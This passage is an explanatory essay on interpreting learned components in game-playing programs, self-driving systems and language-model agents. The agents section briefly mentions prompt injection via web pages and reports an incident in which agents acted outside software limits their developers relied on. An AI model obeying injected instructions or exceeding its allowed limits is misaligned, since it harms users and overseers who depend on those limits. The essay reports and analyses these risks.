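To find out whether a network does only its assigned job, researchers study its *activations*, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. They did not need to look inside a network to find KataGo's weaknesses or to measure how much AlphaGo depends on its search.

### Reading activations and changing them

*Probing* starts with something people can already calculate, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Researchers run the network on many positions, record one layer's activations, and train a simple predictor, called a probe, to determine the answer from them alone. If the probe is right about positions it has never seen, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form. The probe has to be simple because the network's input already contains the whole board, so a powerful predictor could calculate the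 answer itself.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and the network's output is 2a + 0b. If b always equals the number of pieces attacking the king, a probe can read that number perfectly from b, but b has no effect on the output.

An *intervention* can detect this. Researchers change an activation, run the rest of the network as usual, and compare the outputs. The output changes when they change a but not when they change b. Interventions can mislead too, because an arbitrary change may produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. The output may then change only because the network has stopped working properly. Researchers therefore compare the effect with the effect of similar changes elsewhere in the network.

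### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so its network might have represented chess in a way unrelated to human ideas. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed the network for many human concepts. Some came from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, which scores material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops.

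The probes were trained on up to 100,000 positions from human games. A separate probe was trained for each combination of concept, main layer (AlphaZero's network has 20) and version of the network saved during training, which showed when a concept appeared and in which layers. Probes were also trained on the raw input and on a network with random weights. If a probe did better on the trained network than on both of these, the difference had to come from what AlphaZero had learned.

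Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, the accuracy of reading them rose quickly over the first layers and usually levelled off by the tenth. When the concepts were used to predict the network's value output, material and space began to matter after about 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 and became much more important from 32,000. After about 128,000 steps, the weight for each piece approached the value that chess players commonly use.

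Changes in play fitted this order. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the network went from treating all opening moves almost equally to preferring standard ones. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between saved versions before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material, while the one from 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of it. The later version won all 100 games between them.

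This is some evidence for the function premise, because the value output rises with what strong players consider advantages. But a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain in a preprint with the same title why changing the board doesn't easily solve this problem. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers can change the activations instead, but the network may then behave incoherently.

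The list of concepts was also far from complete. The probes could barely detect some concepts, many of them about pawns. When the researchers used a method that groups activations without using human concepts, they couldn't explain most of what it found in the later layers.

A probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy rose through the network's layers. McGrath and colleagues took this as a sign that the network does some planning one move ahead.

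### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

A probe can find only the concepts that somebody has thought of. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used AlphaZero's own search to look for others. In a given position, the search prefers one line of play to several alternatives. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

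v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t

at every step t. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred line and a worse one, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Such a v may represent something that the preferred line has more of, such as active pieces.

Many of the candidates were useless or already familiar. To remove them, the researchers took, for each candidate concept, an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Of the rest, they kept only the concepts that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than activations from human games could, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

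Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% to 47% correct, where a correct solution is the move AlphaZero chose. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. With so few players and puzzles, some of the gain could be luck. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the grandmasters may also have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would help to distinguish this from learning the concepts.

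In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. Schut and colleagues could describe this plan but struggled to say exactly what it had in common with the other examples of the same concept. People can apparently learn something from a network that they can't yet put into words.

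### Lookahead in a chess policy network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program built like AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network without the tree search. The policy network's code contains no lookahead. The network might choose moves by recognising patterns on the current board, or it might consider later moves.

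The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the chessboard's 64 squares. The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the full network solved but a smaller version could not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's moves separately, so the rook move is the third.

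Their main intervention, *activation patching*, uses two runs of the network. They first alter the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and run the network on the result. They then run it on the original position, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the first run. If the network becomes less likely to choose the right move, that square held information it needed. They picked alterations that strongly affected the full network but hardly affected the smaller one, to avoid simple patterns that both networks recognise.

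The effects are in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. The last column shows how a reduction of the stated size changes the probability of a move that started at 50%.

| Intervention | Reduction in log odds | A 50% move falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the square where the third move lands | 1.88 on average | 13% |
| Patch the most sensitive of the remaining squares | 0.55 on average | 37% |
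| Remove one connection from the third move's square to the first move's square | At least 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | 18% or less |
| Hide what the piece could do after the third move | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | 18% or less |

The first two rows are for the tenth of the network's fifteen layers. "Remaining squares" leaves out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which naturally have large effects.

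The connection in the third row is an attention weight, a number that determines how much information one square receives from another. The network calculates about 1.5 million of them for each position. Setting this one to zero had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 in its group together. It seems to supply one square with information about a later move, which the network needs there to choose the current move. For the last row, the researchers found groups of attention weights that follow the legal moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. They blocked these weights only for the piece that makes the third move, and only from the square where it would land.

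A probe gave similar evidence. Given the square where the first move lands, it identified the third move's square in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. In the rook example, a pattern recogniser wouldn't obviously need to pass information from h4 to g6, or to work out what a rook could do from h4 before the rook gets there, though it too might depend on h4 because the mate happens there.

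Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of the original puzzles, choosing those that seemed to require lookahead. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results are weaker for puzzles where the reply lands on a different square. The researchers also tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they claim lookahead but not search, which would mean comparing several lines.

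*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers more than one line of play and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it does so varies greatly between positions.

Lookahead inside the network doesn't always determine its output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the network seems to find the right move in an intermediate layer and then discard it. The study applies Jenner and colleagues' tests to these puzzles and concludes that the lookahead still works but that learned preferences for other moves override it. Predicting the network's moves from the lookahead alone would therefore fail on these puzzles.

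### A network that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it. The network was *recurrent*, meaning that it kept some of its activations from one time step to the next. It had no search code and no simulator for trying out moves, but it performed about as well as programs that plan explicitly, such as MuZero.

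According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), the network also solves 4.7% more levels if it receives the first picture ten times before it has to move. The repeated pictures contain nothing new, so the gain has to come from further computation.

Bush and colleagues (2025) used probes to find a plan in the activations and showed that changing the plan changes what the network does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines the plan in more detail. The network's activations form several grids, called channels, each with one number per square of the level. Many channels correspond to a direction. For example, a high number on a square in the "right" channel means that the network tends to make a move to the right there, either soon or later in the level.

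The weights connecting these channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. To do this correctly, they have to encode where a box ends up after a push, so they contain part of a *transition model*, a rule for what each action leads to. The size of the numbers in the channels works somewhat like a value. When two paths conflict, the one with larger numbers tends to remain and the other disappears. The network learned all this from training that rewarded it only for playing well.

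*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes how the network sometimes gets extra time in normal play by moving back and forth without pushing anything, which the researchers call pacing. Each step gives it another round of computation, so the plan can settle before the network makes a push it can't undo. The extra time helps because the first plan is often greedy and solves part of the level in a way that blocks the rest.

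The researchers also used their knowledge of where the plan is to replace the network's output module with much simpler probes that read the plan directly. The changed system could handle levels unlike those in training. This is good evidence that they had understood at least this part of the network correctly, because the system would probably have failed on new levels if they had been wrong about where the plan is.

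### The boundary in the code and the boundary of the computation

A policy network in a chess program may do some lookahead itself, although the program's designers assigned lookahead to the search. AlphaZero's training encourages this overlap because it rewards the policy network for predicting the result of an 800-simulation search, and looking ahead is one way to predict it.

This doesn't necessarily violate the interface premise, since Leela's policy network still receives a position and returns move probabilities, and the interface doesn't rule out lookahead inside the network. But it weakens some conclusions one might draw from the code. Turning off the tree search, as in the experiments on AlphaGo Zero, removes only the search that people wrote. The gap between the versions with and without tree search therefore shows how much that search adds to any lookahead the network already does.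 Similarly, a limit of 800 simulations doesn't limit how far ahead the whole program looks, since each call to the network may involve lookahead that isn't included in the simulation count.

The finding by Jenner and colleagues probably applies to DeepMind's searchless chess program too. They note that its network is similar in design and strength to the one they studied, so it may also have learned to look ahead. If it has, "without search" accurately describes only the program's conventional code.

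The Sokoban network outputs moves in the game, but it uses some of them to pace back and forth and get more computing time. An engineer who saw only the interface might think the player was confused. If the engineer then added a rule against pacing, the network would have less time to plan and might solve fewer levels. The effect is harmless in a puzzle game, but even with such a narrow interface, the designers' description of the output as "the next move" leaves out part of what it does.

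### What MuZero's model represents

MuZero plans with a learned model of the game. Training is based only on the model's predicted rewards, values and move probabilities, so the model's hidden states don't have to match actual states of the game.

Suppose two rooms in a video game look different, but every sequence of actions earns the same reward in both. Going right three times, for example, earns a reward of 1 in either room. MuZero's network can then give both rooms the same hidden state without making any error in training. It can also ignore the colour of the walls or a clock that doesn't affect the score. The network then has less to represent, but if someone later changes the game so that the colour matters, the model has no record of it. The loss compares predictions only with games that MuZero has played, so the model's predictions after other actions depend on how well the network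 generalises.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the second problem. They trained 20 or more copies of MuZero on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they calculated the error

|Σ γᵏ r_k − Σ γᵏ u_k|,

where k runs from 0 to h − 1, r_k is the reward that the real task gives after each action, u_k is the reward that the model predicts, and γ is the discount factor.

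For sequences of a few actions that MuZero would choose, the error was close to zero. It grew with sequence length, even for MuZero's own play and within the length used in training. It was also larger for actions MuZero was unlikely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors about the better policies that the same program learned later. This is a serious problem for planning, because a search can't discover that an unfamiliar plan is good if the model predicts it is bad.

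To see how much planning the model supports by itself, He and colleagues removed the other learned parts from the search by giving every action the same prior and replacing the value estimates with random play inside the model. The search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much less well than the same search with an exact simulator. When they put the trained policy back as a guide, planning improved modestly on the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

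In both AlphaZero and MuZero, the policy network saves time by directing the search to promising moves. In MuZero, it therefore also keeps the search among actions for which the learned model is fairly accurate. In the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that the model's errors were smaller on the action sequences visited by a search guided by the policy than on those visited by a search without it.

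A repair that works in one program may therefore fail in another, even if their search code is very similar. In the maze experiments by Tamassia and Böhmer, stopping the search from following an outdated policy helped it find a new route, but that search had a correct map. The same change to MuZero could send its search to places where its model is wrong.

Jinke He and colleagues studied small tasks without chance or hidden information, and their results may not apply to MuZero in Go or chess, or to later versions that add other terms to the loss. They suspect that the model helps MuZero mainly by making its value and policy estimates more powerful, and that using the model to search for better plans adds only limited benefit. If so, the dynamics function, which the code uses as a simulator, serves partly as extra network capacity for those estimates.

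### Everything the best Go program knows

People can read all of KataGo's search code, and its training method is public. A challenge posted on an online forum is to understand the rest, meaning everything that the best available Go program has learned about Go. Someone who succeeded could predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an opponent who copies its moves. They could also write a new program that plays the same way without copying the network's weights. They would have to finish before a better program replaced this one.

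The studies of chess networks are far from a full account of what the networks compute. They cover a list of concepts that people chose, some new concepts that nobody can fully describe, and part of the mechanism that one network uses in difficult puzzles. In Go, researchers still don't know for certain why KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups, even though they have all the weights and can test any position.

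The challenge may be impossible in its strict form. Some of the program's knowledge could be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with no shorter description that a person could learn. It's also unclear what it means for a network to know something. A weaker version would accept a system that correctly answers any question about what the program knows, even if no person could remember all the answers.

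Chess endgame tables, which list the exact result of every position they cover, raise the same difficulty in a simpler form. The algorithm that builds them is short and easy to understand, but nobody can summarise what the tables contain, and grandmasters often can't explain why a particular move wins. People can still rely on every entry, because the algorithm works each one out exactly from the rules of chess. KataGo's training algorithm doesn't guarantee that any of its network's estimates are correct.

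## Evidence from modular systems in use

Companies have run software with learned components for many years, and their engineers have recorded what went wrong. The records include problems that laboratory tests miss, such as those caused by a change another team makes a year later. But the engineers rarely ran a second copy of the system with one component changed, as in an ablation, so it is often unclear from the records what caused a failure or how common it is.

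### Maintaining learned components at Google

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers explain why programs with learned components are cheap to build but expensive to maintain. They start from a principle they call "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

An accurate list of a model's inputs doesn't show how much the model depends on each one. Suppose a model has to predict 2x and receives x twice, as inputs x₁ and x₂. It may learn to compute x₁ + x₂. If someone later stops filling in x₂ and it becomes zero, every prediction falls by half, although x₁ still contains all the information the model needs. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a company changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products, and a year later someone deletes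 the code that supplies them.

An *undeclared consumer* is a system that uses a model's predictions without the knowledge of the model's maintainers. For instance, a team might find the predictions in a log file and build its own program on them. Even perfect documentation of the model's inputs and outputs may not mention this program. The interface premise then fails, because the network affects software that has no declared connection to it. Even an improvement to the model may break that software.

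A *correction cascade* begins when engineers have a model for one problem and need one for a slightly different problem. They train a second model to correct the first one's output, and perhaps a third to correct the second. If someone later repairs the first model, the second keeps correcting errors that the first no longer makes. Similarly, the car in an earlier section braked too late after engineers repaired only its distance estimates. Both models' interfaces are documented, and each model sends only the number it should, but the documentation omits the second model's dependence on the first one's mistakes. An engineer who trusts the documentation will therefore think the repair is safe.

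Improving one model can also make the average of several models less accurate. Suppose two models have independent errors, each with a mean squared error of 1. The average of their outputs then has a mean squared error of 0.5. If one model's mean squared error falls to 0.81, but its errors now have a correlation of 0.9 with the other's, the mean squared error of the average rises to about 0.86.

Two systems can affect each other without any software connection. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page on which one system selects products and another selects reviews. Changing either system changes what visitors click on, and both systems train on those clicks. Each system therefore has an undeclared input, as did the circuit that picked up radio signals from a nearby computer.

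Most of the remedies are conventional. Without understanding the network, engineers can restrict access to a model's predictions, keep a fixed copy of an input until they have tested the new version, and use a tool to trace which systems depend on which data.

Sculley and colleagues write from experience and don't count incidents or compare teams, so their paper shows that these problems happen but not how often. They don't claim that learned components are the only source of hidden dependencies. The one disaster they name happened at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

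### From pipelines to larger networks in self-driving cars

The classical design for a self-driving car divides the work into stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Engineers decide what each stage passes to the next, so they can test each stage separately and, after a mistake, look for the first stage whose output was wrong.

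A modular pipeline is easier to debug, but its interfaces discard information. Suppose the perception stage gives an object in the road a 55% chance of being a plastic bag and a 45% chance of being a child, and passes on only the more likely label. The planner then receives nothing that would make it brake. Mistakes also accumulate. If four stages are each right 99% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and any mistake spoils the result, the whole pipeline is right about 96% of the time. Hu (2025), an engineer at the self-driving company Motional, lists both structured debugging and the loss of information, and explains why Motional is replacing its rule-based planner with a learned one.

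Tesla has gone further and uses an end-to-end system, in which one trained network maps raw input to final output. In a February 2026 talk, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said that driving is too tightly coupled to divide into modules. In one of his examples, chickens are standing by a road, and their leg movements indicate whether they are about to cross. A classical pipeline would need a chicken-leg detector to pass this information to the planner, and nobody would think to write one. In another, the car must choose between driving through a large puddle and using the oncoming lane. Separate rules against each are not enough to make this choice, because it also depends on how far ahead the car can see.

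A learned system doesn't need anyone to list these details in advance, but its mistakes are harder to explain. Elluswamy's answer, which he developed in a June 2026 talk, is that the network can produce extra outputs, such as vehicle positions, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the street, or an explanation in words. If the car parks too close to another one, engineers can check whether the reconstruction was wrong.

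Like the probes in the previous section, these outputs show that the network has the information but not that the steering depends on it. If the reconstruction is right and the car still steers badly, the engineers have ruled out one explanation but haven't found the fault. Elluswamy said that checking such outputs lets Tesla make guarantees about rare situations, but "guarantees" is too strong without evidence that the outputs determine the steering.

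Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has moved in the same direction but kept more structure. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network combines camera, laser and radar readings, and a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a third network that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Waymo trains the three together, but they also output descriptions of objects and road features in a format that people specified, so that other software can check the proposed path.

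Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects both a large collection of small specialised models, which it calls "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain, and a pure end-to-end system, which the company considers too hard to understand. Waymo's vice president for onboard software told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car, unlike a chatbot, has no refresh button.

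Waymo's safeguard is a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. The layer resembles the checkers and shields from earlier sections, but Waymo describes it as AI-based, so a proof about fixed code doesn't cover it and its reliability has to be measured by testing. Waymo calls the layer independent, although in its 2025 account the network that proposes paths also generates signals for validating them. If the network and the layer rely on the same perception, both can miss the same pedestrian, as with the runtime monitors described earlier.

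Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, takes an approach closer to Tesla's. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, gives a commercial reason in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve supplies many different customers, and one general network is cheaper to adapt than a separate network for each application.

The companies' self-driving systems may differ less than their marketing suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, who points out that a system made of modules can still be trained end to end. Engineers can connect several networks and use the error in the final driving decision to adjust all of them. The article also notes that Wayve's diagram of its supposedly unified network includes a "safety expert sub-system", whose function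 the author couldn't determine.

Training modules together makes the system harder to analyse, however. In the classical pipeline, the planner receives only the list of objects, so people can read everything it uses. In the Waymo system and the one that GM's *Compound AI* describes, the planner also receives *embeddings*, long lists of numbers whose meaning is determined by training. Engineers can still test whether the list of objects is correct, but the planner may ignore it, so a correct list does not show that the planner used it.

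### What a record of safe miles can show

Both companies support their designs with safety records. Waymo reports that its cars have had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. Elluswamy said that, over more than ten billion miles, Tesla's software has been at least twice as safe as manual driving.

These figures are evidence of how whole systems perform in real conditions, including mistakes that nobody thought to test for. They are weak evidence about modular design, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Waymo's cars have cameras, lasers and radar and use detailed maps, while Tesla's rely mainly on cameras, and the two companies' cars drive in different places. A fair test of the architecture would compare two designs with the same sensors on the same roads.

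Most of the miles in Tesla's figure come from cars with a human driver who has to supervise and can take over, so a crash that the driver prevents doesn't count against the software. Drivers also choose when to switch it on, and may switch it off in difficult conditions. Tesla compares motorways and other roads separately, which accounts for the type of road but not for what drivers do. In Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a chart of paid robotaxi miles, some of them driven with a safety driver, goes no higher than 2.5 million, less than a thousandth of the ten billion.

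Even 200 million driverless miles are too few for a reliable comparison of death rates with human drivers. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet exactly as safe as that would average 2.4 deaths in 200 million miles, with about a 9% chance of none. Serious injuries are much more common, so the same mileage can give better evidence about them.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

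Investigators can learn more about a system's components from one crash than from millions of safe miles if they can see what each component did. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car had a classical pipeline, and its logs recorded how the software had labelled her and where it had predicted she would go. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

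| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors worked, since they detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, when the car was over 100 metres away. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops within 29 metres, so full braking about one and a half seconds before the impact would have prevented it.

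The learned part gave the woman a wrong or unstable label, and the conventional code made the error worse. Whenever the label changed, the tracking code discarded her earlier positions, so the system repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history, although she had been walking steadily across the road. The prediction code also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

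When the software finally recognised the danger, further conventional code delayed emergency braking by one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms were common. It had also switched off the emergency brake built in by the manufacturer, Volvo. The car began to slow down 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian.

The investigators could trace this sequence without studying the network's weights because the pipeline had recorded what passed between its stages. Uber could also see from the records what to change. It made the tracker keep an object's history and removed the pause. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software started braking four seconds before the impact.

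Supporters of end-to-end systems can cite the same crash. Herzberg's steady movement was in the sensor data, but a human-designed interface discarded it. A network that received the whole sequence could plausibly have kept it, though nobody ran such a network on that road. If one had failed there, the investigators would have had no table of labels to read.

Analysing the software component by component would not have shown who was responsible either. The board gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, which had left her without adequate supervision.

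### Language-model agents

A language-model *agent* consists of a model and a harness that lets it use tools, such as a search engine or a program that edits files. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) survey such combinations, which they call "compound AI systems", in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*. They describe each as a function f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the other components, and D the design that connects them.

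AlphaZero's code shows how the search uses the network's outputs, because the search always uses them in the same way. In an agent, the model often chooses which tool runs next, so the order in which components run depends partly on choices made while the agent is working. With ten tools and twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. People can still prove statements that hold for all of them, such as that the agent can't send email if none of its tools can. But if one tool runs any program the model writes, most such proofs are impossible unless something outside the agent restricts that program.

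Using free text as an interface makes a system harder to analyse in another way. AlphaZero's search code can treat a 0.4 from the value network as an estimate of the game's outcome, but if one model writes "the data looks fine" to another, no code can check which data it means or whether the data was examined. A web page that an agent reads can also contain instructions, which reach the model in the same form as its user's instructions.

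Requiring a fixed format solves only part of this problem, and small models may fail to follow the format. *MASLab* (2025) analyses the failures of a system called AgentVerse, in which a model first has to list a team of agents in a prescribed form. With a 14-billion-parameter model, format errors made up 53% of the failures on a general knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test. In these cases the system failed before it produced an answer. *MASLab* chose AgentVerse because its results were unusually bad, so these shares are not typical. Conventional code can detect a format error and ask the model again, but the same check does not catch a false claim in a well-formed message.

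For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) read the records of systems in which several agents work together and sorted the failures into 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the share of failures in each of the three main classes, based on more than 200 records from seven systems.

| Class of failure | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of the system | 41.77% | Repeating a finished step, losing the history of the conversation |
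| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | Poor communication, conflicting objectives |
| Checking of results | 21.30% | Missing or inadequate checks, errors passed on to later agents |

The shares add up to 100%, so they divide the failures among classes and don't measure how often the systems fail. They also don't show that having several agents caused the failures, since a single agent with the same model might have lost track of its task too. To find out, researchers would have to change the harness but keep the same model, as in the comparison on ARC-AGI-3.

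Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models won't be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly organised. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a later collection of over 1,600 records from the same project, gives this as a reason to run agents redundantly and let them agree on an answer. The conclusion may be right, but the records come from the models of the time, so we can't tell from them how many of the failures a stronger model would have avoided.

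The structure of the code influences what goes wrong. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep private information. Some of Cemri's failure types, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise among these agents because each has its own record. Other types appear only because the agents serve different people.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines whether people could predict a system's typical failures from its configuration alone. In one case, agents criticised each other's forecasts and a correct minority opinion disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Both failures make sense given how the agents were connected. The paper describes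 such predictions as feasible at the scale of its small experiment. This is encouraging for analysability, but explaining a few failures afterwards is easier than predicting new ones.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* also cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents ran in endless loops, retried without limit or used up their budgets. Stopping such runs requires no theory, because a counter in the harness can halt an agent after a fixed number of steps, whatever its model returns. Other limits have been less dependable. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that agents had acted outside software limits their developers had relied on that year.

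### When several model calls add anything

Developers often call the same model several times with different prompts and combine the answers. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) proves when this can produce an output that no single prompt could.

The analysis represents an answer as a list of amounts, one for each characteristic it might have. The model returns the answer that scores highest under the prompt, within a budget and the limits of what it can produce. The prompt is less detailed than the answer because it can reward only broad features that each depend on several characteristics.

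Suppose someone wants a reading list that is half economics and half computer science, with no papers that mix the two. The prompt can reward only "economics content" and "computing content", and a mixed paper counts 0.6 towards each. The desired list scores 0.5 on both features, but a list of mixed papers scores 0.6 on both. Any single prompt that rewards one or both features therefore produces a different list from the one wanted. Two model calls, each rewarding only one feature, return separate lists of pure economics and pure computer science papers, which ordinary code can join.

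Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan call this *support expansion*, because the combined answer has characteristics that the separate answers lack. In *feasibility expansion*, the combination is an answer that the model can't produce at all. For example, if the model can't list good references without inventing some, two calls may return the same good references with different invented ones. Keeping only the references that appear in both lists then removes the invented ones, but this doesn't work if both calls invent the same references.

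The last mechanism, *binding set contraction*, applies to answers at the limit of what the model can produce. Suppose the model can include irrelevant papers only if it includes at least as many relevant ones, and the prompt mistakenly rewards irrelevant papers more. Each call then includes as many irrelevant papers as the limit allows. If two calls include different irrelevant papers, keeping only the papers on both lists leaves the relevant ones, and this combined list is no longer at the limit.

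By the paper's Theorem 3.7, a combination can add something only if it achieves feasibility expansion or, compared with each separate answer, at least one of the other two mechanisms. Otherwise a single prompt could have obtained the same result, however crude the prompts are. Feasibility expansion is always enough, but the other two mechanisms sometimes aren't, and the paper gives a stricter condition for exactly when they are.

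The theorem doesn't explain how the network works inside, but it gives developers a reason to ask what a second call is for. It assumes that the model always returns the best-scoring answer, whereas real models vary from call to call. Developers also often combine answers just to make a correct one more likely, which this theory doesn't cover. "Adding something" here means reaching a new answer, which can be worse.

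### Will modular design last?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but a more general method with more computing power later outperforms that program. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, the stages of a driving pipeline also encode human knowledge that will eventually limit performance. Elluswamy said in February 2026 that Tesla's design is "on the right side of the bitter lesson".

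The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people were still applying their ingenuity, but in a different place. Convolutional networks succeeded at recognising images partly because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also objected to the cost of the data and computing power that general methods need, and doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper as quickly as before.

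Later developments mostly favour Sutton on performance. Waymo now uses a few large networks, whereas the industry used to use many small ones, and a chess network without search has reached grandmaster level in fast games. But Sutton named two general methods, search and learning, and AlphaZero keeps them in separate components. His argument counts much more against putting human knowledge of Go into the program than against dividing the program into a search and a network.

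He was also writing about what makes systems capable. Waymo keeps objects and road features in a readable form mainly so that other software can check the car's plans. This reason still applies when more computing power is available, although a company that cares only about performance may decide that the check isn't worthwhile.

Eric Drexler expected modularity to last for a different reason. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that even extremely capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a limited task and limited resources. One service might translate documents, another might design a circuit, and others would develop new services. Together, they could do anything a single general agent could, without any component pursuing long-term goals of its own. If he was right, people could choose to keep their systems modular without losing much capability.

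The main objection is economic. Gwern Branwen made it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), before Drexler's report appeared. A system that can act by itself is faster than one that waits for people to connect its parts, and a system that chooses its own calculations and data can learn more efficiently. Competing companies would therefore replace limited services with agents. Drexler answered that agents can also be useful as services, as long as each has a bounded task, and that building them doesn't require one agent that does everything.

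Today's language-model agents fit neither description well, because they use many separate tools, much as Drexler imagined, but a single general model usually chooses which tool to use and interprets the results. The tools have narrow jobs that people can specify, but the model does not, and its task is bounded by its instructions and the limits that the harness enforces.
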